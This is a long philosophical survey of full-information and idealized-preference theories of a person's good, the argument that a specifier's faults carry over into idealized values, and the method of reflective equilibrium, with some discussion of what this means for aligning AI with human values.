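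Beaulieu (1997) offers a reply that requires fewer concessions. Rosati objected that full-information theories identify people with their present motives and so can't properly address questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu suggests counting a person's ideals among those motives. The tactless woman may have no empathy but still want to be someone her friends can trust, in which case her advisor can appeal to that ideal. This reply would not help with a woman who has no such ideal. Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted, and he leaves it open.

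### An advisor with no tastes of its own

Rosati also argues that the idea of a fully informed advisor is incoherent. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is simple because eating one doesn't change the taster. But choosing whether to live with sympathy for other people or stay stubbornly obtuse about them determines which sensibilities a person will develop and which they will stifle. Normally, only a certain sort of person can appreciate each life. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change like a chameleon, and Rosati thinks it would have no personality left on which to base a preference.

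Norlin objects that the argument against a fully informed version of a person shows only that such a being is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. Beaulieu, according to gwern, argues that a good enough memory would let an advisor appreciate conflicting points of view. Similarly, people have favorite flavors even though they don't taste two at the same instant.

The difficulty comes when the advisor has remembered both lives and has to choose between them. If he has become obtuse again, he will remember the sympathetic life as a long series of other people's problems. If he has become sympathetic, he will remember the obtuse life with embarrassment. He could form a preference either way, so Rosati may be wrong to say that no choice is possible. But somebody has to decide which character he has when he chooses, and that decision may determine which life he prefers.

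### Knowing in advance what one will do

Baker's own objection concerns knowledge of the future. An omniscient agent knows every future event, including its own actions. It knows what it will do from evidence such as the state of its brain and the laws of nature, as well as from its decisions. Baker argues that someone who is certain from such evidence that they will do something can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it.

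An ordinary writer may know from experience that he won't finish a paper without a deadline, but he can still sensibly consider finishing it, because this time might be different. An omniscient agent can't think that it might act differently than it expects. If it is certain that it will drink tea, it can't will itself to believe otherwise, and it can't rationally decide on coffee while it has that certainty, so coffee is not an option it can choose. In response to earlier versions of this argument, David Hunt objected that the mere truth that someone will drink tea does not make it inevitable. Baker agrees that this holds for most people, but he argues that a perfectly rational agent who is already certain of its future would have to reason like a fatalist.

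One reply is that an ideal agent does not need to deliberate. Railton has argued that much rational behavior comes from unreflective dispositions, which conscious reasoning corrects when they go wrong. An agent whose dispositions never went wrong could do without such reasoning. Baker thinks Michael Smith cannot use this reply, because Smith tries to explain all reasons for action by what an ideal agent would do or advise, and wants that agent's desires to survive critical reflection. Baker grants that a theory like Brandt's, which requires only that desires survive information, may avoid this problem.

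Baker sets aside theories that cover only a person's own good, such as Railton's, though he suspects that his argument threatens some of them. The obvious fix is to keep the advisor from knowing its own decision in advance. Baker objects that this gives up some knowledge to make deliberation possible, and he knows of no argument that any one way of doing so is best. This seems a small problem for Railton's purposes, because Lonnie-Plus needs to know about dehydration and Lonnie's stomach, and he can probably advise Lonnie well without knowing beforehand what his advice will be.

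### What the actual person can foresee

Even if a fully informed advisor could exist, the actual person would have to work out what it would say. Sobel's claim that some lives can be judged only by living them is a problem here too, because the person has not lived those lives.

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices such as becoming a parent, emigrating or going to war. These experiences can teach people something they could not have learned any other way and can change what they care about most. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who accepted say they love it and that you can't understand until you try. You can't imagine the new life well enough to evaluate it beforehand, and if you accept, you will evaluate it with a vampire's preferences.

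This shows that imagining yourself into the position, one common way of finding out what an informed version of you would want, fails for some of the most important choices. Sidgwick's perfect forecast and Lewis's imaginative acquaintance both depend on the ability to do this. There may still be a fact about what the informed version would want.

Someone considering parenthood could instead look at how satisfied parents of similar background and temperament say they are, much as people already trust strangers' ratings of hotels and restaurants. That might well improve the prediction, but many people feel uneasy about basing such a decision on statistics. One reason for unease, besides habit, is that parents who say they are glad have acquired a parent's preferences, just as a teacher who became a banker would acquire a banker's. An accurate prediction that one will be glad may therefore leave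 open whether that gladness should count now. Paul suggests asking whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, whatever it turns out to be. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a way to weigh the preferences of past, present and future selves.

### What an advisor could justify

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, sets aside whether the advisor could exist and asks how it would decide what to want for the actual person. The advisor's wanting something for the person is not enough to make it good for that person. John may want his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, but this wish reflects John's goals and doesn't show what is good for the neighbor. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent makes the definition of a person's good circular, since being benevolent means trying to promote someone's good.

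Shemmer therefore requires that the advisor be able, at least in principle, to justify its advice to the person or to someone the person has reason to trust. He then looks for a reading of Railton that meets this condition. If the advisor wants a new desire to just appear in the person's head, it is wishing for an inexplicable break in their psychology. If it imagines that the person already has all its information, it is in effect advising itself. Shemmer prefers a reading in which the advisor may want a person to have a desire only if it would be rational for the person to adopt that desire on learning that the advisor wanted this.

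The case of a man who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin is easy, because someone could show him his mistake and he already wants to stay alive. But suppose the only ice cream he has eaten is chocolate, and his fully informed advisor has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer thinks the advisor can't justify recommending vanilla unless it serves some goal the man already has. The advisor can't appeal to a general desire for pleasure, because desire theories are supposed to explain what pleasure is. The advisor also can't say that mango would give the man the same delight he once got from something else, since nobody can verify that two people's delights feel alike. The advisor's tastes also keep changing, because every moment of life adds new experience, so they provide no fixed basis for advice.

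Shemmer's most persuasive case is about a man in the mood for an action film who goes to see the new James Bond. It is a good action film, but he has a terrible time because watching it makes him long for something subtler. He would have loved a drama. Most of us would say the drama would have been better for him, but nothing anyone could have told him beforehand would have given him good reason to want it. On Shemmer's reading, the advisor therefore can't recommend it, and the theory gives the wrong answer.

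Shemmer probably underrates what a person could learn from an advisor's record. If the man's friend had recommended ten films he wasn't in the mood for and he had loved all ten, he would have good reason to trust the eleventh recommendation, even though neither could explain it. Such a record would cover films and ice cream, but not choices people make only once, such as having a first child.

### Settling for the information available

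Shemmer concludes that we must either reject Railton's definition or accept that a person's good depends on their stable desires together with information that is publicly available, at least in principle. Others had already considered requiring less than full information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require knowing everything about one's options. He thinks Rosati might accept a theory in which "full" information meant everything the person is *capable* of knowing. Mark Murphy, in a 1999 paper that gwern quotes, says that a theory requiring less information might avoid both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms, though he himself rejects all appeals to hypothetical desires.

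A modest condition also makes prediction easier, since living people can sometimes meet it, but the answer then depends on when someone asks. Loeb objected that restricting information to the science of a person's own day would make their good implausibly relative. Imagine a heavy smoker in 1900 who has studied everything then known about tobacco and still wants his cigarettes. On the constitutive reading, smoking is good for him until researchers discover its harms. On the evidential reading, he has good evidence by the standards of 1900 that smoking is good for him, but that evidence is misleading. Only the first conclusion is absurd, so limits on information suit the evidential reading much better.

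In *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, the philosopher Hawkins describes people whom information may not help at all. One is Celie, in Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, whose husband beats her and tells her for years that she is stupid and ugly. Celie knows that some women leave such men, but she leaves only after she has long known two women who refuse to put up with similar treatment. Facts about her abilities would have helped, because she badly underestimates herself. But Hawkins suspects that Celie could have known everything she was capable of and still failed to value the life she could have had.

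Hawkins makes a stronger case with the economist Amartya Sen's example of a housewife dominated by her husband. Suppose she is malnourished because the men of the family eat first, and she believes a woman's place is to serve. Someone then tells her about the healthier and more pleasant lives she could lead elsewhere. If her belief rested entirely on a mistake about women's intelligence, correcting the mistake would remove the belief. But it may not rest on any such mistake. She may see clearly that she has to choose between a pleasant life and a subservient one, and choose to serve.

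The philosopher L. W. Sumner tries to deal with such cases by counting only values that are a person's own. He draws on a test from John Christman, under which a value is not a person's own if she would have resisted acquiring it had she paid attention to how that was happening. The test sometimes works. In the film *Water*, set among Hindu widows in the 1930s, a devout widow begins to see her values differently when she hears that the rules condemning her to poverty exist to save families the cost of feeding widows.

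Hawkins replies with the example of a girl whose loving parents send her to a school that teaches subservience and punishes independent thinking. The girl trusts her parents, and if she had reflected on her education at the time, she might well have approved of it, because she never had the values needed to recognize it as oppressive. Hawkins admits that she hasn't ruled out a better test. She also grants, for the sake of argument, that full information is possible, so returning to the stronger requirement would not solve the problem. Someone who thinks the housewife would be better off leaving may have to say that her commitment to serving should count for less, which she may never accept.

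## The argument that the specifier's limits carry over into the ideal

The housewife is badly placed to judge whether her commitment to serving should count for less, because her judgment is what other people doubt. But anyone who judges in her place also grew up learning to admire some kinds of people and look down on others. A person who designs an ideal version of themselves has the same problem, because they have to decide what counts as an improvement before they have improved.

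### The argument in five steps

1. What a person would ideally want depends on which idealization procedure they go through.
2. Somebody has to choose the procedure.
3. Whoever chooses it has the very faults it is for removing, such as ignorance, bias and poor reasoning, and those faults affect the choice.
4. Nothing independent of the chooser's own attitudes can show that they chose badly.
5. So the chooser's faults carry over into the procedure, and from there into the preferences it produces.

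A man who admires toughness and distrusts pity might say that his ideal self would know more, think faster and be free of sentimentality. When this ideal self turns out to have little sympathy for people in trouble, the man concludes that he was right to be hard on them. If his hardness is a fault, the procedure keeps him from correcting it. People may also have motives they would rather not examine. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, thinks that morality is largely a status game and that people lose status by admitting they are playing it.

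The argument is about specification. Even someone who could predict the output of every procedure perfectly would still have to pick one.

Moral realists think some things are valuable whatever anyone wants or believes, so they reject step 4. On their view, whether people in trouble deserve help is a matter of fact, and the tough man's ideal self may get it wrong. A bad procedure would mislead him about what is valuable without changing it. But this fact is useful only to people who can discover it, and realists' methods for doing so are as open to bias as anyone else's. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could shape the future, argues that if realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as alien. They might avoid learning it, or learn it and not care.

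Subjectivists think value depends on people's attitudes, so they can't appeal to such a fact. Those who define value by idealized attitudes can resist the argument in several other ways. They can deny that anyone has to choose a procedure, because reason picks out the same one for everybody. Michael Smith's view that fully rational people would all have the same desires comes close to this. They can let the actual person's wishes settle the procedure and say that these wishes can't be mistaken, so nothing that carries over is a fault. Or they can let the ideal self choose the procedure, since it doesn't have the faults mentioned in step 3. An error theorist, who thinks nothing is really valuable, can resist the argument more easily, because on this view there are no facts about value for a procedure to get wrong.

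The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once held, as his best guess, that value depends on idealized attitudes. In a 2021 essay he examined these ways of fixing the procedure and found a problem with each. He asks the reader to imagine Clippy, a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a slot in its design. Anyone could make Clippy smarter and then check the slot to see that its goal hadn't changed. But nobody would need to idealize Clippy to find out what it values, because they could read the goal in the slot. Human values are mixed together with beliefs and habits rather than stored in a separate slot, so nobody can simply tell a procedure to improve a person's thinking and leave their values alone.

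### Leaving it to the facts

The most promising procedure that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes is to give the person full information, which prevents mistakes about means. Carlsmith also finds it attractive for a deeper reason: a person who knows everything has nothing left to learn from the world, and whatever remains to be decided is up to them.

Carlsmith tests the idea by imagining himself with full information. He would need far more memory than a human has, so he gives this version of himself a brain the size of a galaxy and calls it *galaxy Joe*. Galaxy Joe shows him its ideal world, which is full of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light around in elaborate patterns, computing something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says that what they compute is a little like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and admits that it is probably not conscious. Carlsmith could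 create this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake.

Carlsmith stipulates that he would want the machines if he became galaxy Joe, but he can't tell whether he would have discovered something wonderful on the way or gone wrong. People do trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow, but a patient can find out how an oncologist's earlier patients did. Carlsmith has no such record of how galaxy Joe's recommendations turned out for people like him. He also points out that we would hardly ask a galaxy-brained descendant of a dog whether to put the dog down, and it isn't obvious why humans are different.

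Full information may not be enough to settle what someone wants. A person who knows every fact about a friend's secret can still be torn between loyalty and honesty. Theorists therefore add traits such as empathy, vivid imagination or calm to the idealized person. Each addition needs a defense. For example, the facts alone don't show why it is better to consult people when they are calm than when they are passionate, even though doing so seems sensible.

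Forethought calls such choices "free parameters" and lists several more: how much weight to give first intuitions relative to simple theories, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far someone is willing to move from their starting point. Forethought also doubts that a subjectivist could accept an objectively correct setting for them. People usually become subjectivists because they distrust objective values. A subjectivist told that the correct procedure is one they dislike could reasonably ask why they should follow it instead of the one they prefer.

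### Persuasion and manipulation

Any procedure that exposes a person to new ideas has to distinguish learning from brainwashing. Carlsmith's example is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists without falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would turn her into an egoist too. If she read it, she would say it had opened her eyes, but now she considers it brainwashing. It is unclear whether her ideal self should have read it.

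When an orator convinces someone that two plus two is five, we can check the arithmetic and see that something has gone wrong. There is no such check on the novel if value depends on the reader's attitudes. Carlsmith considers a different test, which came out of discussions with the researcher Carl Shulman. It treats an influence as suspect if it would have worked whatever its message. A flashing pattern that could make people believe anything fails this test. But the test also casts doubt on a man's love for his home town, since he would have loved another town if he had grown up there. The novel passes because its effect depends on what it says.

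Another approach looks at the conditions under which someone's preferences change. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which is concerned with systems that shape the preferences they serve, asks whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, remain able to revise their ends, and have a say in how the system works. These are good questions, and they would identify the problem with what Celie's husband did to her and probably with the school that taught subservience. But the altruist knows exactly what the novel will do to her, can choose not to read it, and can read something more generous afterwards. If she is still sure that the novel would corrupt her, she is relying on her present view that egoism is bad.

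This may be the right thing to rely on, but it protects her altruism, and the tough man would like the same protection for his toughness. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) gives manipulation as an example of a philosophical question on which a mistake by very capable AI could do permanent damage. Such an AI would have to apply the human idea of manipulation to forms of influence that humans can't understand, and there may be no single correct way to extend the idea that far.

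### Letting the actual person choose

The altruist could decide for herself that her ideal self does not read the novel. More generally, a person's actual attitudes could determine the idealization procedure. If someone asks why her ideal self is calm and well-read, she can answer that this is the kind of person she wants to be. Yudkowsky describes this part of his proposal with the phrase "more the people we wished we were".

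Carlsmith raises three problems. People are often as torn about how to reflect as about what to value. A man may want to trust his gut on some days and his principles on others, and his preference may also depend on what he has been reading or even what he ate for breakfast. Telling him to use the method he endorses is then circular, because he needs a method to decide which one he endorses.

The approach also lets attitudes about reflection override all others. Suppose a woman wants her colleague to fail and wishes she didn't want this. Most people would say her ideal self has lost the spite. But both attitudes are desires, and one being about the other doesn't explain why it should take priority. Similarly, most people think that their values should be consistent and that nobody should torture their family, but few would give up the second belief to satisfy the first.

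Another problem Carlsmith raises is that if a person's current attitude to reflection defines the right procedure, the person can't be wrong about how to reflect. Suppose a father believes in following impartial principles wherever they lead, and then learns that they would lead him to stop caring especially about his own children. He could accept this, or he could decide, as most fathers would, that there was something wrong with his way of reflecting. If his current attitude defines the right procedure, the second conclusion could not be correct.

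A cult member may believe that the best way to reflect is to read only what the leader approves. An outsider wants to reply that the member wouldn't think so if he knew more.

### Letting the ideal person choose

Under that reply, the idealized person decides how to idealize. This is circular unless there is an independent way to choose which idealized person to ask, because the idealized self that the cult member would specify has read only approved books.

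A procedure is *self-ratifying* if its product would endorse it. Carlsmith thinks this property is far too easy to satisfy, so it doesn't make the circle harmless. If someone brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips, they could presumably also make him grateful for it. He would even have a good reason to approve of the brainwashing, because it had led to a great many paperclips. The egoist novel and the tough man's procedure ratify themselves in the same way.

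*Constructive Alignment* (2026) contains a formal condition that is open to this objection. Let τ be the path that a person's interaction with an AI system takes, and let θ<sub>T</sub> be the person's preferences at the end of it, at time T. The score for "reflective endorsement" is

J<sub>refl</sub>(τ) = D<sub>refl</sub>(τ; θ<sub>T</sub>),

where D<sub>refl</sub> measures how far someone with the final preferences supports the path that led to them. This would catch changes that people come to regret. It would give full marks to a change that removed the capacity for regret. The paper notes that one could require endorsement over a period of time instead of only at the end. If the period began before the change, the altruist's early objections would count against the novel. But so would a teenager's objections to being sober, even if at thirty he is very glad that his parents insisted.

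Self-ratification is still useful as a filter. If a procedure horrifies the people it produces, their horror is some evidence against it. But many procedures pass this test, and self-ratification gives no way to choose among them.

Someone could add an outside check, but the checker might be mistaken too. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as whatever he would want if ten copies of him thought for a thousand years and took no step that ten more copies would reject after thinking for another thousand. But he can always describe a more careful procedure, and he immediately asks why he should use ten copies and not a hundred, and why nobody is checking the checkers.

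He says this regress is not a problem for someone who only wants advice better than their own first thoughts. An author stops proofreading when another pass seems unlikely to find much, and never has to show that the book is perfect. The regress is a problem for the constitutive reading, on which one particular procedure has to be the one that makes things valuable. It would also be a problem for the person seeking advice if each further round of correction changed the advice substantially.

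### Instruments that are better than their makers

Step 5 is open to question because limits don't always carry over from a maker to the thing made. People with ordinary eyesight build telescopes, and programmers write chess programs that beat them. Machinists can even make a flat metal plate without a flatter one to copy, by scraping three rough plates until each fits both of the others. Two plates can fit together when one is slightly domed and the other slightly hollow, but three plates that all fit one another in every orientation must be flat.

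Many of a specifier's limits don't carry over. Fred doesn't know which box holds the diamond, but "the box I would pick if I knew" still describes the right one. Someone who is bad at arithmetic can ask what they would choose if they were good at it. A person can point to a gap in their knowledge without being able to fill it, as long as they know the gap exists. The faults that do carry over are the ones the specifier doesn't recognize or regards as virtues, such as the tough man's contempt for pity.

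This weakens the argument, though it may be stronger when the improved being is very different from the one describing it. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, tells a series of stories in which ants try to align humans with what ants want. One attempt turns out to prevent humans from doing science. The ants could hardly have made an exception for science, since they don't know it exists. Conitzer thinks the problem may be fundamental, but he allows that people who work on aligning AI have in mind a much smaller gap than the one between ants and humans.

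Telescope makers can also test a new telescope by reading the name on a distant ship's bow and confirming it when the ship comes in. This is *calibration*, checking an instrument on cases with known answers before trusting it on others. Carlsmith argues that we never get this kind of feedback in ethics. We can learn how moral opinion changes and where people come to agree, but their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

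A person could test a procedure for idealizing their preferences against their firmest convictions. If the procedure led them to favor torture, almost anyone would reject it. This test catches the worst failures, but it can't correct firm convictions that are themselves mistaken, such as slaveholders' belief that slavery was justified.

*Can AI do philosophy?*, by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes Shulman's proposal to calibrate on a different subject. Several superintelligent AIs would reason in different ways, some giving more weight to intuition and others to simplicity. People would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physics and forecasting, and then ask those AIs about ethics. But ethics may call for different methods. Simplicity may be a good guide in physics because the laws of physics happen to be simple, and what matters to people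 need not be. Ethical conclusions may also depend on having the right intuitions, which success at forecasting would not reveal. A reader's comment on Forethought's newsletter suggests adjusting for such differences by careful reasoning, which seems sensible, although nobody has calibrated that reasoning.

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a ladder of judges. People can usually recognize better philosophy than they can write, much as a mediocre pianist can tell that a concert pianist is better. So philosophers could train an AI somewhat better than themselves by grading its reasoning, that AI could grade the next, and so on. Each judge grades skill rather than agreement, which should keep its opinions from being passed on to later AIs. But a superb Kantian and a superb utilitarian might both get top marks, in which case the process would not identify a single best judge.

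Bentham's Bulldog is still fairly hopeful, and puts the chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60 percent, partly because people know many things they can't check. For example, we know that the universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago with false traces of a past. If we can know this without a test, the lack of a test doesn't show that moral knowledge is impossible. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks step 4 follows simply from the lack of experiments in ethics. It helps the tough man less, since he thinks he knows that pity deserves contempt.

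### Betting on convergence

This matters less if most reasonable procedures reach the same result, and recent AI systems have encouraged some people to hope that they do. *Dialogue* is a conversation about whether good is a "natural abstraction", a concept that very different minds would all arrive at. One participant argues that the leading language models grasped it between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and no longer merely mirror human values. The models' agreement is less striking because they all learned from human writing.

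Forethought expects much less convergence, at least if realism is false. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after ten meters but far apart after a hundred miles. Most people have done very little moral reflection, so their present agreement may show only that they have not reflected enough to diverge. It is also partly agreement about means, since health is useful whether one cares about pleasure or about getting what one wants. The comparison assumes that reflection does not draw people toward the same views. If arguments do draw them that way, more reflection will bring them closer together. Researchers have begun to study the question with computer simulations.

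Someone who is unsure whether different routes of reflection converge might still bet that they do. If the routes converge, a person who sets aside their present convictions and defers to reflection will reach the answer. If they don't, no end point is better than another, so the person appears to lose nothing by making the bet.

Lukas Gloor, who wrote a series of essays defending moral anti-realism, objects that it has no downside only for people who don't yet have firm values. He compares morality to athletic fitness. Someone trying to become as fit as possible may discover that the ideal marathon runner and the ideal sprinter have different bodies, and that neither is fitter in an absolute sense. An undecided athlete can wait and see. But a woman who has loved distance running for years would lose something if an open-ended program of training turned her into a sprinter, and it wouldn't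 console her that sprinting is just as good. She would lose the same kind of thing the undecided athlete hopes to gain, an ideal that she cares about after thinking as well as she can.

Gloor doesn't recommend refusing to reflect. He thinks that everyone's view of the options is partly obscured, and that people who have missed a large part of them should be very open-minded. He also points out that reflection is less neutral than it sounds. In most versions of the thought experiment, the person has unlimited time, and the world's troubles are put on hold until they finish. Someone who reflects in such comfort may never feel the urgency that leads people to devote themselves to relieving poverty, and may therefore end up with different values.

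The objection is persuasive about the runner but less so about the housewife, whose conviction may be equally firm because other people worked to make it so. How much someone would lose by reconsidering a conviction therefore depends partly on where it came from, which is hard to tell from its strength.

### What most candidates agree on

Carlsmith also considers tolerating some indeterminacy. Perhaps there are many candidates for his ideal self, none of them privileged, but they would still agree about a lot. Hardly any plausible version of him wants to eat as many bricks as possible or fill the universe with helium, so it would be a mistake for him to pursue either. He might also reasonably prefer the world that any of these candidates would create to the one he would create without further thought.

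On this approach, a bounded reasoner only has to work out what nearly all the candidates share. That is much easier than predicting the exact values of one vastly more intelligent descendant, and the specifier can leave many details open.

How much the agreement is worth as evidence depends on whether the candidates could have disagreed. Suppose three procedures each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three will be right about 34 percent of the time and all three wrong about 3 percent, so when they agree, they are right about 93 percent of the time. If they all share the same source of error, their agreement is no better evidence than a single procedure's answer, which is right 70 percent of the time. Three ideal selves designed by the tough man would agree about pity, so he should learn very little from their agreement. He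 would learn more by including a few ideal selves that he finds slightly embarrassing, or one suggested by someone who dislikes him.

The candidates also agree only up to a point. Forethought imagines two moral views, each with a ranked list of improvements to the world. Both lists begin with curing diseases and ending extreme poverty. Further down, one might include lives of pure bliss and the other lives full of satisfied ambitions, and eventually no plan can serve both. Agreement among the candidates is therefore a better guide to what to do next, and to what to avoid, than to what the best possible world would be like.

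### Improving in small steps

A person could also make one improvement at a time, without describing the ideal. Supporters suggest starting with changes that look good from almost any point of view, such as getting enough sleep, and moving on cautiously to changes that are harder to reverse. Millgram (2019) recommends a similar shift in the study of agency. Philosophers have tended to understand real people as defective versions of an ideal agent, and he would start from bounded rationality instead.

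Dai would probably find this too relaxed. He thinks people need a breakthrough in understanding how philosophy works, one that shows the right way to reflect on values and is convincing enough for everyone to accept. Carlsmith disagrees in his 2026 essay. He thinks people need to take the next few steps well, and that they have never known the whole path in advance.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) gives a mathematical account of one such step. Its agents are bounded and think about an option by dividing it into more specific ones. Suppose a woman gives a holiday in Norway a value of 10 and staying at home a value of 8. She hasn't considered whether she would go in summer or winter, or what she would do there. She thinks careful thought is equally likely to raise Norway to 14 or lower it to 6. The average is still 10, as required by the paper's *refinement reflection principle*,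 under which the value someone now puts on an option should equal the value they expect to put on it after more careful thought. Thinking is still worthwhile because she can stay at home if Norway drops to 6. She will end up with 14 or 8, which is 11 on average, so she should be willing to give up as much as 1 to think it through.

The altruist does not regard the novel in this way. She is certain that reading it would greatly lower the value she puts on helping strangers. If reading it counts as more careful thought, the principle implies that she should already care less about strangers. If she isn't willing to, she can't regard reading the novel as more careful thought. People can therefore use the principle to find out which changes they trust, but not whether their trust is well placed.

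A thousand small changes may also add up to someone the original person would have hated. Each change may look fine to the person who makes it, but that person is already slightly different from the one who made the last change. Supporters suggest giving an unchanged copy of the original person the power to veto changes. That would prevent the worst drift, but the copy would have all the original's faults and might well veto some of the best changes.

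### Choosing instead of discovering

Carlsmith concludes that some of this can't be discovered. Suppose a person should do whatever they would do with full information, and they now have full information. If they ask what they should do, the answer is whatever they would do in exactly this situation, which they still haven't decided. If the ideal self only tries to work out what an ideal self would choose, it will never choose anything. At some point somebody has to make a choice that doesn't copy an existing answer, and Carlsmith thinks the actual person may as well make some of these choices now.

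On this view, other versions of a person can advise him but have no final authority. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that ideal self. If the friend would become like Voldemort under certain conditions, he has to decide how to respond to that fact, as with any other.

This view avoids the inheritance argument by denying that any ideal determines what is valuable for a person, which leaves no ideal for the specifier's faults to spoil. People can still make mistakes about means and get bad advice. But the view makes it hard to explain how one of these basic choices could be better than another. Choosing a career doesn't feel like picking between identical options, and someone who commits to a set of values late at night after a quarrel seems to have made the choice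 badly. Carlsmith says he has no worked-out account of this. Gloor, who largely agrees with him, adds that people can't avoid such choices by leaving them to a later, wiser self, because doing so is already a choice to trust a process of reflection over their present convictions.

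## Reflective equilibrium and the arguments against relying on it

*Reflective equilibrium* is the usual method in moral philosophy for thinking through one's present convictions and deciding how far to trust them. A person starts with whatever they already think and adjusts their particular judgments and general principles to one another until they fit. The term also refers to the state in which this process ends.

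### How the method works

Nelson Goodman proposed the method in the 1950s to explain what justifies rules of inference. On his account, we amend a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. Goodman admitted that this was circular but thought the circle was virtuous.

Rawls brought the method into ethics and gave it its name. He started from *considered judgments*, which people make confidently when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. Suppose a woman has four such judgments about lying:

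- Her brother did wrong when he lied to their mother to get money out of her.
- It is fine to tell a friend that you like the ugly scarf he knitted for you.
- A wife did wrong when she told her husband that his failing business was doing well, to save him worry.
- A doctor did right when he told a dying man that he would recover, so that his last weeks would be happy.

She begins with a *kindness principle*: a lie is acceptable if it spares the hearer pain. This fits her judgments about her brother and the scarf. But she is sure the wife's lie was wrong, even though it spared the husband pain, so she changes the principle. Under her new *consent principle*, a lie is acceptable only if the hearer would have agreed to hear that sort of lie. This fits her judgments about all three cases.

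In the next round she considers the doctor. The dying man would have wanted time to make peace with his son, so the doctor did wrong under the consent principle. This time she keeps the principle and changes her mind about the doctor, so her principle and her judgments now agree.

If she stops here, she is in *narrow* reflective equilibrium, because she has only matched a principle to her initial judgments with small corrections. To reach *wide* reflective equilibrium, she would have to consider every principle that her judgments might plausibly fit and all the relevant arguments. Norman Daniels, who did most to develop this version, added background theories, such as theories of what a person is or how societies work. For example, the woman might need to know how doctors' lies affect patients' trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls doubted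 that anyone could reach wide reflective equilibrium, and he compared his own theory of justice with only a few familiar rivals.

Wide equilibrium is therefore another idealization. In *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, Tristram McPherson, a critic of the method, suggests why it might interest philosophers more than people's actual views do. A person may be one reasonable argument away from abandoning what they now believe, whereas someone in wide equilibrium has already heard all the arguments.

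### Whether the starting judgments deserve any trust

Brandt thought reflective equilibrium amounted to "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices." He saw no reason to think that being very confident of a judgment makes it credible. Making the judgments fit together does not obviously make them credible either, since a work of fiction can be fully coherent.

Peter Singer offers an evolutionary explanation for some of these judgments. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Joshua Greene and colleagues found that brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered cases like the footbridge. Singer suggests that humans evolved a strong reaction to killing at close quarters because their ancestors could kill in that way, while nobody could kill by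 diverting a trolley until the last century or two. He thinks it doesn't matter morally how long a way of killing has been possible, so the reaction should carry no weight.

Rawls's conditions on considered judgments don't remove this worry, because a calm and disinterested person can still be prejudiced. The conditions may even exclude judgments that should be kept. McPherson repeats Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath's point that if people must ignore judgments from which they stand to gain, the oppressed must ignore their own views about oppression. If Sen's malnourished housewife began to suspect that she should eat as much as the men do, she would have to set the thought aside because she would benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem with Rawls's requirement that judgments be held confidently. Someone with far-right convictions who was faintly attracted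 to equality would have to discard the attraction because it is faint.

Most defenders reply that wide equilibrium can take these criticisms into account. Singer's account of evolution is a background theory, and anyone it convinces can revise their judgments to fit it. Daniels adds that a background theory must rest on different judgments from those that already support the principle. Suppose the woman defends her consent principle with a theory that people have a right to run their own lives. The theory gives the principle new support if she holds it because of what she thinks about voting and marriage, but if she holds it because of her judgment about the wife's lie, she is counting that judgment twice.

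Daniels's condition prevents double counting, but it doesn't guarantee that the judgments come from independent sources. The woman's views on voting, marriage and lying may all have come from her parents.

In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) try to find a single version of the method that can answer all the main objections. They agree with Brandt that coherence cannot create credibility out of nothing, and they require that some of the judgments in the final state have credibility of their own. Agreement among independent judgments, like agreement among independent procedures, adds support only if each is better than a guess. If three judgments on a yes-or-no question are each 50 percent likely to be right, the answer they share is still only 50 percent likely to be right.

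Beisbart and Brun think that normal people can tell fairly well which of their judgments are credible, and that everyone except a thoroughgoing skeptic has to assume this. They point out that the method's critics use intuitions too. Singer, for example, regards some basic moral principles as rational intuitions. But Brandt could distrust people's moral judgments and still trust their judgments about what they see and remember, since people often discover their mistakes about those. Beisbart and Brun leave it to other theories to say which moral judgments are credible. They also assume, but don't show, that many weakly credible judgments can support one another enough to justify a conclusion.

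Beisbart and Brun have a better answer to the complaint about reshuffling. They say people must look for principles that are simple, usable and cover many cases, as well as agreeing with their judgments. The woman could have avoided every conflict by adopting a separate rule for each of her four lies, but then she would have had no theory of lying. At the other extreme, she could pick any theory she liked and change all her judgments to match. Beisbart and Brun rule this out by requiring her not to change the subject. They say a theory on which promises have no force at all is hardly a theory of promises. Between these limits, she may have to give up much of what she started with.

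### Equilibrium on a bad rule

The method also depends on how people reason when they make adjustments. The philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett discuss this problem in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980), using evidence that some people make systematic errors in reasoning.

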